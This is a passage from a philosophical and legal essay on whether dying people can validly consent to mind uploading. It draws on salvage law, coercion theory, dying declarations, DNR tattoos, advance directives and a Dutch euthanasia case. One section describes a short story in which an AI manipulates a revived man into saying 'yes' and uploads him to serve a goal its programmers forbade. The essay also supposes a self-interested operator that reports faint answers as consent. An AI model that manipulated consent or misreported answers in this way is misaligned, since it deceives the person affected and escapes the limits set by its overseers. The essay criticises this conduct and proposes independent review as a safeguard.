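American courts have faced a similar question in cases about rescue at sea. In *Spreckels v. The Jessomene*, a tug captain allegedly threatened to abandon a ship unless her master agreed to pay $12,000. The court said that if the ship had been in imminent danger of wreck, the master's consent was "given under compulsion, and therefore not binding". But in *The Elfrida* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a high price alone was not enough to invalidate a contract that paid only on success. The rescuers had risked earning nothing, which justified a higher fee.

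The 1989 Salvage Convention turned this approach into a rule. Under Article 7, which Ireland adopted in its *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Wreck) Act, 1993*, a court or arbitrator may annul or modify a contract if someone entered into it "under undue influence or the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable", or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work done. The rescuer need not have caused the danger, exploited it or known about it. Danger alone is not grounds for changing a contract whose terms are fair.

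### Keeping the rescue and changing the terms

This remedy suits uploading when the dying person wanted the rescue and objected only to its terms. Suppose an operator will scan Ruth only if her upload works for it without pay for fifty years. She prefers that to death, but she would prefer being uploaded without the labour to either. A court could cancel the labour and leave the upload running, knowing that this is closer to what Ruth wanted than the bargain she made. Cancelling the whole agreement would not help her, because nobody can restore her brain, and switching off the upload would take away the one thing she gained.

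The operator could still charge a reasonable fee. Judges reward salvors generously to encourage future rescues, and Article 7 lets them raise a payment as well as lower it. If courts voided every bargain a desperate person made, fewer people would offer to rescue others.

Terms about money and labour are easy to revise. A term that let the operator alter Ruth's tastes would be harder to revise, because the altered upload might defend a term that a court would strike out. The court should therefore judge the terms by what Ruth wanted when she agreed. It would also help if the operator only made the upload and ran it faithfully until someone independent had reviewed the agreement.

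Most marine salvors use a similar arrangement, a standard contract called Lloyd's Open Form, under which the parties agree to the rescue at once and an arbitrator in London sets the reward afterwards. The captain therefore doesn't have to negotiate the price while the ship is in danger. An uploading contract could similarly cover only the scan and an unaltered upload, leaving the price and everything else for later. It would need an arbitrator whom the operator did not control, since otherwise the upload would be negotiating with whoever runs the computer it runs on.

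Salvage law is a poor model for someone who doesn't want to be rescued. In *The August Legembre* (1902), a French captain had hired two tugs and refused a third, but one of the two would not do the job without the third. The third tug joined in anyway, and the court granted it a moderate reward because a prudent captain would have accepted its help. The 1989 Convention likewise allows payment unless the owner or master has expressly and reasonably forbidden the service. That may be acceptable for a ship, which can't consent or refuse. But if Ruth is competent and refuses the scan, nobody may destroy her brain on the ground that a prudent woman would have agreed.

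### Four rescuers

In the first case, an operator comes across Ruth by chance and offers to upload her without conditions. The operator played no part in her illness and isn't keeping her from anything better. Her alternatives are terrible, but the operator hasn't made them worse, and nobody owed her better ones. Nobody is threatening or exploiting her. If she understands the offer, her consent is as valid as the appendix patient's.

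An operator that attaches conditions is harder to judge. The rescue may require some conditions, such as paying a fee that covers its cost or accepting that the upload will run slowly because computers are scarce. It does not require the fifty years of labour, and an operator that insists on them is exploiting her. Joel Feinberg would go further and call the offer coercive. In his example, described by Kiener, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this could coerce the mother even though the millionaire did not cause the child's illness.

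Feinberg's example is persuasive partly because the millionaire wants sex and the woman doesn't. He could pay for her treatment without it. Once she has had sex with him, a court cannot strike out that condition and keep the rest of the bargain, because she has already suffered the wrong. Ruth's scan is what saves her, and the labour comes later, so it makes sense to treat her consent to the scan as valid and her agreement to the labour as unenforceable. The same reasoning applies to Celest-A.I.'s cancer patients, who could survive only as ponies. If they wanted to survive, their consent to the scan could stand, but it would not follow that they had freely agreed to become ponies.

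Suppose a hospital has a drug that would give Ruth several more years, and tells her it will withhold the drug unless she agrees to the scan. She would normally have received the drug, and the hospital owes it to her, so this is a threat by either baseline, and her consent is invalid. If the hospital instead hides the drug and says that uploading is her only hope, it isn't threatening her in Nozick's sense, because it hasn't told her what it will do if she refuses. Her consent is still invalid, because the hospital has deceived her about her alternatives. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. His argument applies to a hospital that hides the drug, but not to one that has run out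 of it.

A threat that has no effect is an exception. Most theorists think coercion has to succeed, so a robbery victim who believes the gun is fake and hands over money out of pity has not been coerced. Ruth might likewise have wanted to upload regardless of what the hospital did with its drug. Her consent could then be valid, but the hospital would have to show this from something she said before it threatened her.

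The last operator arranged the danger itself, as Celest-A.I. did when, in TV Tropes' account, it let an explosion maim Greg. Once he is bleeding, any offer to save him makes him better off than he would otherwise be. The predictive baseline gives a sensible answer only if the comparison starts before the explosion, when he was still healthy. Nozick's test also misses the case because the AI never told him that it would let him get hurt if he refused. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises the whole tradition that descends from Nozick for concentrating on threats and the pressure they put on a person's will. He would ask whether one party uses its greater power to limit what the other can do, as plainly happens to Greg.

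Greg's agreement therefore cannot excuse the AI. The AI still owes him a rescue because it helped to put him in danger, and it should use an ambulance if there is one. If uploading is the only means left, his answer still matters because it is the best evidence of whether he would rather be an upload or die. A passer-by with a scanner could treat his yes as valid consent, having done nothing to put him in danger. The AI could act on the same answer, but it would still wrong him by destroying his brain. A permission rule should explicitly bar operators from counting an agreement as permission if the person gave it to escape a danger that the operator created or had a duty to prevent.

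### What to say when there is no time

An emergency also limits how much anyone can explain. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, doctors in Britain have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would probably think significant. The judges allowed an exception when a patient needs urgent treatment but is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. It does not cover someone like Ruth, who can still listen. If she has ten minutes left, the operator still has to give her an explanation, but it should be a shorter one.

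The operator must tell the patient at least enough for her to understand the choice she is making. An operator might say: "The scan will destroy your brain, and we can't undo it. Afterwards a computer will run a model that thinks and acts as you do. Some people believe that would be you, and others believe you would be dead. The procedure works about half the time. We would control the computer, but we wouldn't change the model without its permission. If you say no, we'll keep you comfortable, and you will probably die tonight."

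The explanation takes about half a minute. It leaves out how the scanner works, which most patients don't need to know, but it must include the disagreement about survival. Ruth is agreeing in order not to die, so whether she would survive is the most important fact about the procedure. If nobody knows, the operator should tell her so. The operator should also mention any treatment that might keep her alive, and check that she has understood.

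She would need to hear much more if her answer also settled where the upload would live, whether the operator could copy it and what work it would do. Leaving those questions open, as Lloyd's Open Form leaves the price open, reduces what she has to understand in her last minutes. An operator that insists on settling them all at the bedside ought to explain them to her first, and if it doesn't have time, it should ask her to agree to less.

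Sometimes the operator causes the shortage of time. The judge in *Cargo ex Woosung* thought that salvors went too far if they used false statements or stirred up "ungrounded fears" to make a master accept their help. An operator does the same if it exaggerates how close Ruth is to death, or, in effect, if it knew about her heart for a month and waited until the last evening to mention uploading. In either case, it cannot rely on the emergency to justify telling her less.

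If Ruth has less than half a minute, or if pain or delirium keeps her from following even a half-minute explanation, she cannot give valid consent then. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man with a burst appendix because nearly everyone in his position would want to live. Nobody can assume that nearly everyone would want to be uploaded, so the operator would need evidence of what Ruth wanted.

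## What a person's final words can establish

Even if Ruth is too confused to give valid consent, she may still say something about uploading before she dies. Suppose a nurse mentions the scanner, and Ruth opens her eyes, says "yes, do it" and drifts off again. How the operator may act on those words depends partly on what consent is, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades.

### Whether consent is a decision or an act

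Some philosophers think that consent happens entirely in the mind and that expressing it only lets other people know. Heidi Hurd thinks a person consents to something by intending that someone else do it, while Larry Alexander thinks they consent by deciding that they have no moral complaint against it. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that a person makes a promise only by communicating it to the other party, but they deny that the same is true of consent.

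Others think consent is something a person does. Hurtig quotes John Kleinig's view that "a communicative act must have occurred" before anything changes between the two people. David Owens likewise requires the person to communicate consent intentionally. Dougherty (2019) argues in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that consent always requires public behaviour, and that it requires communication when the stakes are high. Several philosophers require both the decision and the communication. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that none of these is the only thing that can turn a prohibition into a permission.

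Alexander and Dougherty disagree about a dying man who has decided he wants the scan but can no longer move or speak. On Alexander's view, he has consented, so an operator that scanned him would not wrong him, although it would be to blame if it had no good reason to think him willing. On Dougherty's view, he has not consented and the scan would wrong him. Dougherty can add that it would wrong an unwilling man far more, since he argues, writing about sexual offences, that acting without a person's consent is much worse when it is also against their will.

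A woman might clearly say yes to please her son, having privately decided against the scan. Alexander would say that she has not consented and that the operator has made an innocent mistake. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, thinks that saying yes can be enough, because consent is useful to the person giving it only if saying yes settles the matter. In her example, Arnold asks Beth, a conscientious surgeon, for an operation that he would like but doesn't strictly need. If Beth's permission depended on a decision hidden in Arnold's mind, nothing he said or signed could assure her that she had it. She might reasonably refuse to operate, and Arnold would go without because he couldn't prove what he was thinking.

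Bolinger limits this to behaviour that people generally know to be a signal of consent and can avoid without undue burden. Someone who tells a flatmate to borrow his car for the weekend can't complain afterwards that he didn't mean it, because he could easily have kept quiet. For something as serious as surgery, the signal must be very easy to avoid. A weak signal isn't enough if a mistake would mostly harm the person consenting and the other party could get a clearer answer by asking.

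### Permission and evidence

Saying "I agree to the scan" can grant permission, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise. It can also be evidence of what the speaker wants. Usually it is both, and nobody needs to distinguish between them.

In American courts, hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Suppose a nurse testifies that a dying man told her "the watch is in the drawer". If the dispute is about where the watch was, his statement is hearsay, because the court has to trust that he was right. If he said "I give you my watch" and the dispute is about who owns it, his words are part of the gift. Lawyers call such words a verbal act, and the hearsay rule does not apply to them.

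Delirium can prevent a patient's yes from giving permission while leaving some of the evidence it provides. To grant permission, a speaker must be responsible for the words, which on Bolinger's account means being able to avoid saying them. A delirious patient who says yes to whatever the nurse asks does not have that ability. An operator that knows about the delirium also has a reason not to take the yes in the ordinary way, as with Bolinger's example of a cancelled signal, a tornado siren that sounds while an announcer explains that it is only a test. The mental accounts give the same result, because a patient who stops following the explanation halfway through has not decided anything about the scan.

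Words can be evidence of a person's wishes under much weaker conditions than they can count as consent. A toddler who howls at the sight of his coat is not competent to refuse it, but his father learns that he doesn't want to wear it. Ruth's words are evidence that she wants to be uploaded as long as people who want this are more likely to say them than people who don't. The more her delirium has weakened the connection between what she wants and what she says, the weaker that evidence is.

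### How courts treat the words of the dying

Courts normally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they have long made an exception for dying declarations. Under Rule 804(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge in a homicide or civil case may admit what a person said about the cause or circumstances of their death while believing it was imminent. *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence* (Lau, 2018) traces the exception to a medieval maxim that a dying person should not be presumed to be lying. In *Rex v. Woodcock* (1789), an English court said that at the point of death "every motive to falsehood is silenced", because the victim expects to answer to her Maker soon. The committee behind the modern American rule dropped the religious reasoning but had little doubt that "powerful psychological pressures are present".

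Many lawyers remain unconvinced. The court in *State v. Dickinson* (1877), which the Daily Journal quotes, called such declarations "a dangerous kind of evidence", and Judge Richard Posner has called the exception a fossil. Even if the rationale is sound, it doesn't help much with Ruth, because it concerns honesty and nobody suspects her of lying. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in evaluating testimony, and a delirious speaker can be sincere but fail on all three. The exception also covers only reports of how someone came to be dying, which a wound or a weapon may confirm, whereas nothing in Ruth's room can confirm that she wanted to be uploaded.

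Lau looked for research that directly tested whether dying people tell the truth and found none, because the experiment would be unethical. He turned to suicide notes and to prisoners' last statements before execution. Both tend to be affectionate and concerned with other people. Love and practical instructions are the most common themes in the notes, and in a British collection of 172, twice as many absolved other people as blamed them. In a study of 251 last statements from Texas, only 13 blamed someone or something else.

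These people had time to choose their words, and Lau acknowledges a considerable gap between them and a fatally wounded person answering questions. Their words don't show how delirious people speak. But if people near death think mainly about those they are leaving, Ruth may say yes for her grandchildren's sake. A competent person can validly consent for that reason. If Ruth isn't competent, and the operator can judge her wishes only from her words, it could easily mistake kindness to her family for a wish to live as an upload.

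### Two men with "do not resuscitate" tattoos

Even a tattoo, which is permanent and takes some effort to get, can leave doctors unsure what a patient wants. In 2017 Gregory Holt and his colleagues described, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a 70-year-old man who arrived unconscious at a Florida hospital with DO NOT RESUSCITATE tattooed on his chest. According to Gizmodo's *Unconscious Patient With ‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Causes Ethical Conundrum at Hospital*, the word NOT was underlined and his signature was underneath. He had no identification, and staff could neither wake him nor reach his family. They decided at first to ignore the tattoo, on the principle that doctors who are unsure should avoid irreversible actions.

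The hospital's ethics consultants disagreed, according to University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*. They thought it most reasonable to infer that the tattoo expressed an authentic preference, and the doctors wrote an order not to resuscitate him. Social workers then obtained a copy of an official state form that matched the tattoo. He died without anyone attempting resuscitation.

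Cooper and Aronowitz (2012), in *DNR Tattoos*, had already described a 59-year-old man with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest who was in hospital to have part of his leg amputated. He was awake, so he could tell his doctors that he wanted them to try to resuscitate him, though not for long. He had got the tattoo years earlier as the penalty for losing a poker bet with fellow hospital workers while drunk. When someone suggested having it removed, he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

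The Florida consultants treated their patient's tattoo as evidence. It was fairly good evidence, because the underline and signature made it less likely that he had got it after losing a bet. ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency physicians, objected partly that the tattoo was the wrong kind of act. Nobody had witnessed or notarized it, and nobody could tell whether the man had understood the phrase or whether he was refusing chest compressions, a breathing tube or drugs. *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues, 2018) called it "most troubling" that the doctors had ever planned to override him. Kenneth Goodman, who advised the doctors, told WHYY that if they accept a paper form when the patient might have changed his mind, they should accept a tattoo too.

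Separating the two roles resolves much of this disagreement. The tattoo may have been strong evidence that the man would refuse treatment, even if it failed as a formal refusal. The state form was itself a refusal, but the doctors had made their decision before they saw it. If the poker player had arrived unconscious instead, the same reasoning might have led doctors to let him die against his wishes.

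### How much a yes is worth

How much a patient's yes establishes depends on her state when she says it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 per cent of dying patients like Ruth want to be uploaded. A lucid patient says yes 95 per cent of the time if she wants it and 5 per cent of the time if she doesn't. For a delirious patient, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates, and real ones would vary with the illness and the question.

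Of 100 lucid patients, 20 want to be uploaded, and 19 of them say yes. Of the 80 who don't want it, 4 say yes. A lucid patient who says yes is therefore willing in 19 cases out of 23, or 83 per cent. Of 100 delirious patients, 11 willing and 36 unwilling ones say yes, so a delirious patient who says yes is willing in 11 cases out of 47, or 23 per cent. That is three percentage points higher than the operator's estimate before hearing the answer.

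Often the operator won't know whether the patient is lucid or delirious. If delirium is 60 per cent likely, whatever the patient wants, a yes makes it 38 per cent likely that she is willing. Delirious patients in this example say yes about twice as often as lucid ones, so a yes raises the probability of delirium from 60 to 75 per cent. An average of the 83 per cent for lucid patients and the 23 per cent for delirious ones must use that updated probability. Using the original 60 per cent would give 47 per cent, which is too high.

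| State of the speaker | Probability that she is willing after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid | 83% | 1% |
| 60% likely to be delirious | 38% | 9% |
| Delirious | 23% | 17% |

Asking a delirious patient again doesn't help much. It would take 14 independent yeses in a row to bring the probability above 80 per cent, and the patient's answers wouldn't be independent, because the same confusion could produce all of them.

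How sure the operator needs to be that the patient is willing depends on how bad it is to upload someone who didn't want it (a wrongful upload) compared with letting someone die who wanted to be uploaded (a wrongful death). If a wrongful upload is *r* times as bad as a wrongful death, uploading does less expected harm than not uploading when the probability that the patient is willing is above *r*/(1 + *r*). If a wrongful upload is four times as bad, the operator should upload only if that probability is above 80 per cent, and only the lucid yes in the table is enough. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent and any yes is enough, even a delirious one. For the patient who may or may not be delirious, the operator should upload only if a wrongful upload is less than about 0.6 times as bad as a wrongful death.

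People will disagree about *r*, and it won't be the same for every patient. An unwilling patient with a year to live loses that year, while one with ten minutes to live loses much less time. In both cases, the operator creates an upload that the patient didn't want to exist.

### When nobody has given permission

The obvious objection to these calculations is that someone who probably wants something has not necessarily permitted it. A man who is nearly certain that his neighbour would lend him her ladder should still ask. Even philosophers who think consent is a mental state distinguish it from wanting. Bolinger mentions a host who consents to someone he dislikes coming to his party, though he would rather they didn't. A person can also want something without having decided to allow it.

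With different numbers, the example shows how little the calculation depends on permission. Suppose 30 per cent of patients want to be uploaded and the threshold stays at 20 per cent. A delirious patient who says no still has a 26 per cent chance of being willing, so the operator would scan her. It would also scan everyone who had said nothing. Since no single answer from a delirious patient could stop the operator, it is not following a permission rule.

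Good odds don't remove responsibility for a mistake either. In another of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says he watched the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed to the operation. The doctor is not to blame for operating, but she wrongs the patient and owes the patient compensation. An operator that scans a delirious woman on a guess is in a similar position at best. If the guess is wrong, the only one left to compensate may be the upload she didn't want.

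Sometimes, though, nobody can give permission in time, and waiting is also a choice. Doctors face this whenever a patient's heart stops. *Technique for chest compressions in adult CPR* advises them to begin at once if they are unsure whether the patient has refused resuscitation, and to stop if a valid do-not-resuscitate order is found. ACEP Now recommended the same approach for the tattooed man, because doctors can withdraw treatment later. Doctors don't need permission first, partly because treatment keeps the patient's options open.

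Scanning a dying patient's brain for upload destroys it, but if the operator waits, the illness will destroy it. Both choices are irreversible, so the Florida doctors' principle of avoiding the irreversible path gives no guidance. A strict rule against scanning without permission would also prevent the scanning of every willing patient who could no longer give it.

This is a good reason to let an operator consider probabilities when no permission or refusal is available, but it does not make a delirious yes sufficient. An operator that acted on every delirious yes in the example would upload 36 unwilling people for every 11 willing ones. It would destroy the brains of the 36 itself, whereas if it did nothing, illness would kill the 11. Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save, which favours requiring a probability that the patient is willing nearer 80 per cent than 20.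 Hardly anything a delirious patient said could raise the probability that high, so the operator would need other evidence, mostly from before she fell ill. If it found enough, it might be justified in acting without permission, but it should not record that she had consented.

The operator might also be able to make the mistake less serious. If a scan would still work shortly after death, the operator could wait until Ruth's heart had stopped, then scan her brain and store the record without running it. If she had been unwilling, she would lose none of her remaining life, and the operator would have time to look for better evidence and could delete the record if it learned that she had objected. But it would still have done something to her body that she hadn't allowed.

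### Nods, silence and figures of speech

So far the example has assumed that the operator can recognise a yes. In a Michigan murder case that Lau describes, the victim was still alive when the police came but could only move his lips. He nodded when asked whether he had mouthed "Bald Head", and nodded again when asked whether he had mouthed "Raw Head", the defendant's nickname. The second nod may have been a correction, or he may have been nodding at whatever he heard. UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts* lists a North Carolina case in which a burn victim also answered by nodding, but only after explaining aloud who had started the fire and why. The court therefore did not have to rely on nods alone.

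An operator can check a nod by also asking a question where a nod would mean the opposite. If a dying patient nods at both "Do you want the scan?" and "Do you want us to leave you alone?", neither nod shows what she wants. If she can still speak, "What would you like us to do?" is a better question because it doesn't suggest an answer.

Some clearly worded answers don't show whether a dying person consents. "I don't want to die" sounds like a request to be uploaded, but someone who believes an upload is only a copy could mean that she wants a doctor. "I suppose so" might be consent or a way of ending the conversation. "Whatever you think best" leaves the decision to someone else, but doesn't show that she wants the operator to make it. The operator should ask what she means while she can still answer. Once she can't, it should give her words only the weight it would give them if it didn't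 know which answer was convenient.

Silence is even weaker evidence. Dougherty thinks that failing to protest is too ambiguous to be consent, even when the person is willing. Ruth might be asleep, thinking, quietly delirious or too polite to refuse. If willing and unwilling patients are equally likely to say nothing, the probability that she is willing stays at 20 per cent after she says nothing. Bolinger allows that presuming consent might be defensible for life-saving surgery, given how much people have at stake. It would be much harder to defend for a procedure that four patients in five don't want.

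Figurative speech causes the opposite trouble, because listeners can read too much into it. According to Plato, Socrates's last words were "Crito, we ought to offer a cock to Asclepius". Asclepius was the god of healing, and philosophers have long looked for a deep meaning in the remark, such as the idea that death is a cure. Lau suggests that Socrates was simply giving his friends an instruction, as many people do before they die. Crito promised to see to it and asked whether there was anything else, but Socrates didn't answer.

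Ruth, whose mother died years ago, might say "take me home" or "I want to see my mother." An operator that can simulate her house and her mother may be tempted to treat this as a request to be uploaded. But she could be confused, remembering, speaking of heaven or asking for comfort. Lau cites several anecdotes of dying soldiers who called for their mothers, and nobody thinks they were making a practical request. Ruth's family may know how she talks well enough to rule out some readings. If several remain, and only one involves destroying her brain, the operator can sit with her and keep her comfortable without deciding which is right.

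### An interpreter that wants a yes

In the short story *Utopia, LOL* (Strange Horizons, 2017), an AI called Allocator revives Charlie, who had been frozen with an incurable illness. It offers him a tour of the future and asks whether he consents. When he says "I suppose so", Allocator apologises that its safety measures prevent it from inferring consent. He says "Yeah", and it tells him that it requires a "Yes". He says "Yes, then" and lies down, and Allocator uploads him. It had told him only that he would experience a simulated reality and could return whenever he liked. Allocator later reveals that it wants someone to pilot a mission to nearby stars, because its programmers confined it to the solar system.

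Allocator applies a strict test to the word itself but takes little care over what the word refers to. A strict test of expression gives little protection if the party that wants the answer also writes the question. That party may also choose when to ask, decide which noises count as speech and report the result to everyone else, all without lying. A company that charges for each upload has a stake in the answer, as does an AI whose goal counts every upload as a success.

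Suppose, in the same example, that 30 per cent of lucid patients' answers are too faint to make out, whether or not the patients are willing, and that the operator reports every faint answer as a yes. The operator then reports a yes for 96.5 per cent of willing patients and 33.5 per cent of unwilling ones. The probability that a patient is willing after a reported yes falls from 83 to 42 per cent, but anyone who didn't know how the operator treats faint answers would still believe the higher figure. This happens even though every patient is lucid and the operator has not changed any answer it could hear clearly.

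Selective asking similarly weakens the evidence. If an operator asks a delirious patient three times and reports only whether she ever said yes, the report will be positive 91 per cent of the time if she is willing and 83 per cent if she is unwilling, assuming that her answers are independent. A positive report therefore raises the probability that she is willing from 20 to about 21 per cent. An operator with a stake in the outcome can also reach the wrong conclusion after hearing every answer correctly, by overestimating how many people want to be uploaded or by deciding that a wrongful upload isn't so bad.

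Bolinger thinks the case for holding someone responsible for a mistake about consent is stronger when they gained from it and the other person didn't. An operator should therefore bear the burden of showing that the yes was real. It should keep a recording of everything that anyone asked Ruth and everything she answered. Somebody who gains nothing from the upload should decide beforehand how the questions will be worded and what will count as an answer. Other listeners could then transcribe her answers without knowing the questions, so that they don't mistake a mumble for the word they expect.

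Relatives can be biased too. A son who can't bear to lose his mother may hear a yes in any sound she makes, while an heir who would have to share the estate with an upload may hear a no. Both may know her voice better than any stranger, so the operator should still ask them, separately, what she meant, before either learns what the other heard.

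## When final words contradict earlier wishes

Agnes refused to be uploaded for twenty years. She told her children that an upload would be a puppet with her voice, and she wrote that nobody was to scan her even if she was dying. Now she is delirious, and when a nurse mentions the scanner she says "yes, please". Daniel wanted to be uploaded for just as long, and signed a consent form. He is delirious too, and when the technician comes in he says "no" and pushes her hand away.

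A competent adult may change their mind at the last moment, and their latest answer governs even if it contradicts an earlier document. It is much harder to say which statement governs when the person lacks capacity and may not regain it in time. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with dementia.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the decision a person made while competent should usually take priority. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that we should respect people's choices, even ones that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. He rejects the explanation that people know their own interests best, because we let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. That explanation would also be a weak reason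 to follow an advance directive, since people are poor judges of what would be good for them in a condition they have never experienced. Someone with serious dementia has lost the ability to shape their life by their values, but a competent person uses it when deciding how others should treat them later. Dworkin calls the right to make such decisions for one's future self precedent autonomy.

One of Dworkin's examples is close to Agnes's case. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. After an accident leaves him deranged and in need of blood, he demands it. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate the man's autonomy if he would later recover his reason and be appalled. But if the man were in his right mind and simply found that he wanted to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if he were sure to regret it tomorrow. On this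 view, the refusal stands unless he changes his mind while competent.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin also distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which concern whether the things one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with a sailor who cares about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies, but there is no point in giving a woman dolls because she enjoyed them as a child.

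Dworkin applied the distinction to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a refusal of life-saving treatment in case she developed dementia, and that she later caught a treatable pneumonia. He argued that her doctors should let her die because her critical interest in how her whole life went outweighed the pleasure she would get from living longer.

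On this view, Agnes's refusal stands and the operator must not scan her. Daniel's permission also stands, so scanning him over his protest would respect his autonomy. Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences", and that there may be good reasons to give in to an incompetent patient who begs for life, though doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. He also requires that the patient actually made a past decision that contemplated their present circumstances. Agnes did this when she wrote about dying. If she had only remarked that healthy people who upload are fools, her children could not treat the remark as a refusal on the grounds that she would have wanted to refuse.

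### Dresser and Jaworska on the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so a surrogate should do what is best for the patient as they are now. Dworkin replied that critical interests, like the sailor's, can outlast a person's awareness of them. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser answered that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She would therefore be readier than Dworkin to treat Margo's pneumonia. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she based limits on directives partly on the duty to protect people with disabilities.

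Dresser's position is based on a patient's interests, so it doesn't require obeying whatever the patient said last. If an upload would be the same person, scanning could save Agnes's life, and Daniel's too, despite his protest. If it would only be a copy, neither of them gains anything from the scan, and the operator should keep them comfortable. Dresser's argument is also weaker for delirium than for dementia, because Margo had settled into a changed life with its own pleasures, while Agnes has been delirious for only one night. But Daniel's fear of the technician is a present harm, and the form he signed years ago doesn't reduce it.

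Some philosophers give more authority to what the patient wants now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin thinks autonomy protects people's ability to control their experience by making choices, and a patient may keep that ability long after losing the capacity for complex decisions. *Advance decisions in dementia*, a reply to Dworkin, also argues that patients with dementia keep some right to make present choices because choosing gives them a "sense of liberty". These arguments help Daniel more than Agnes. Daniel doesn't need to understand the scan to control whether someone touches him, but Agnes's yes gives her little control over an outcome she can't follow.

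The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, where she disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. A person who values something doesn't just want it but also thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may be too forgetful to run her own affairs but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks that such a patient's present values have authority, and that a surrogate should work out how to put them into practice.

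By that standard, "yes, please" is not enough to override Agnes's refusal. If she kept saying through the night that she had to be there for her grandson, her surrogate should take that seriously. It still might not justify the scan, since she had always thought an upload would leave him with a puppet. Daniel's "no" would carry more weight if he said he wanted to be buried beside his wife than if he was pushing away a cold hand.

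Jaworska has since gone further and argued that even a patient who can no longer value anything may have an interest in survival that outweighs serious interests of their earlier self. She thinks a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life. An interest in survival would favour Agnes's yes, but only if she would survive as the upload. Some philosophers also deny that a person with severe dementia is the same person who wrote the directive. There is much less reason to think that a few hours of delirium make someone a different person.

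### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have decided a case that resembles Daniel's. A woman whose mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in 2012. She signed a directive asking for euthanasia and later revised it. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, compares the two versions. In the original, she asked to receive euthanasia while she was still somewhat competent, once she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed the timing to "when I consider the time right", and ended by saying she trusted that doctors would perform it "at my request". In both versions she made clear that she did not want to go into a nursing home.

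In 2015, while living at home, she often said that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". Early in 2016 she moved into a nursing home, no longer able to decide about euthanasia. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) quotes a court's description of her there. She roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. But when the geriatrician asked her directly, she answered several times that it was not yet bad enough, and another doctor found her cheerful.

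In April 2016, when the woman was 74, the geriatrician put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. As the geriatrician gave her the lethal drugs, the woman woke and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician finished. The geriatrician later said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she didn't want euthanasia, because someone with such advanced dementia could no longer attach any meaning to those words.

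A review committee found that the directive was too unclear for something irreversible, and that the geriatrician should have stopped when the woman moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, adding that people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Whether the movement was resistance was disputed. According to a ministerial letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, a disciplinary ruling found that it need not have been, because the woman might have been startled or reacting physically to the injection.

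A criminal court acquitted the geriatrician in 2019. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld that judgment and overturned the warning. It held that doctors may interpret a directive in light of other evidence of the patient's intentions, such as her conversations with her family doctor. They could therefore conclude that this woman wanted euthanasia once she needed a nursing home, even though she had written about choosing the time herself. The court also held that contrary remarks made after a patient has lost the ability to form a will do not automatically withdraw the request. It allowed doctors to give a sedative beforehand because a patient with advanced dementia may behave unpredictably.

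A patient's words still matter after she loses the capacity to express a will. In its English summary, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) explained that a doctor cannot proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition does not match the one she described. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees now advise doctors that contrary signs from when a patient could still express a will may count as withdrawing the request. The date of each "not now" is therefore very important, but nobody can determine exactly when a slow illness removes that capacity.

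Buijsen thinks the court may have reached the right answer but didn't justify it, because it relied on old parliamentary debates and never discussed the patient's fundamental rights. The Dutch Act allows a doctor to rely on a directive when a patient can no longer express her will. He points out that this condition, read literally, would cover only someone in a deep coma.

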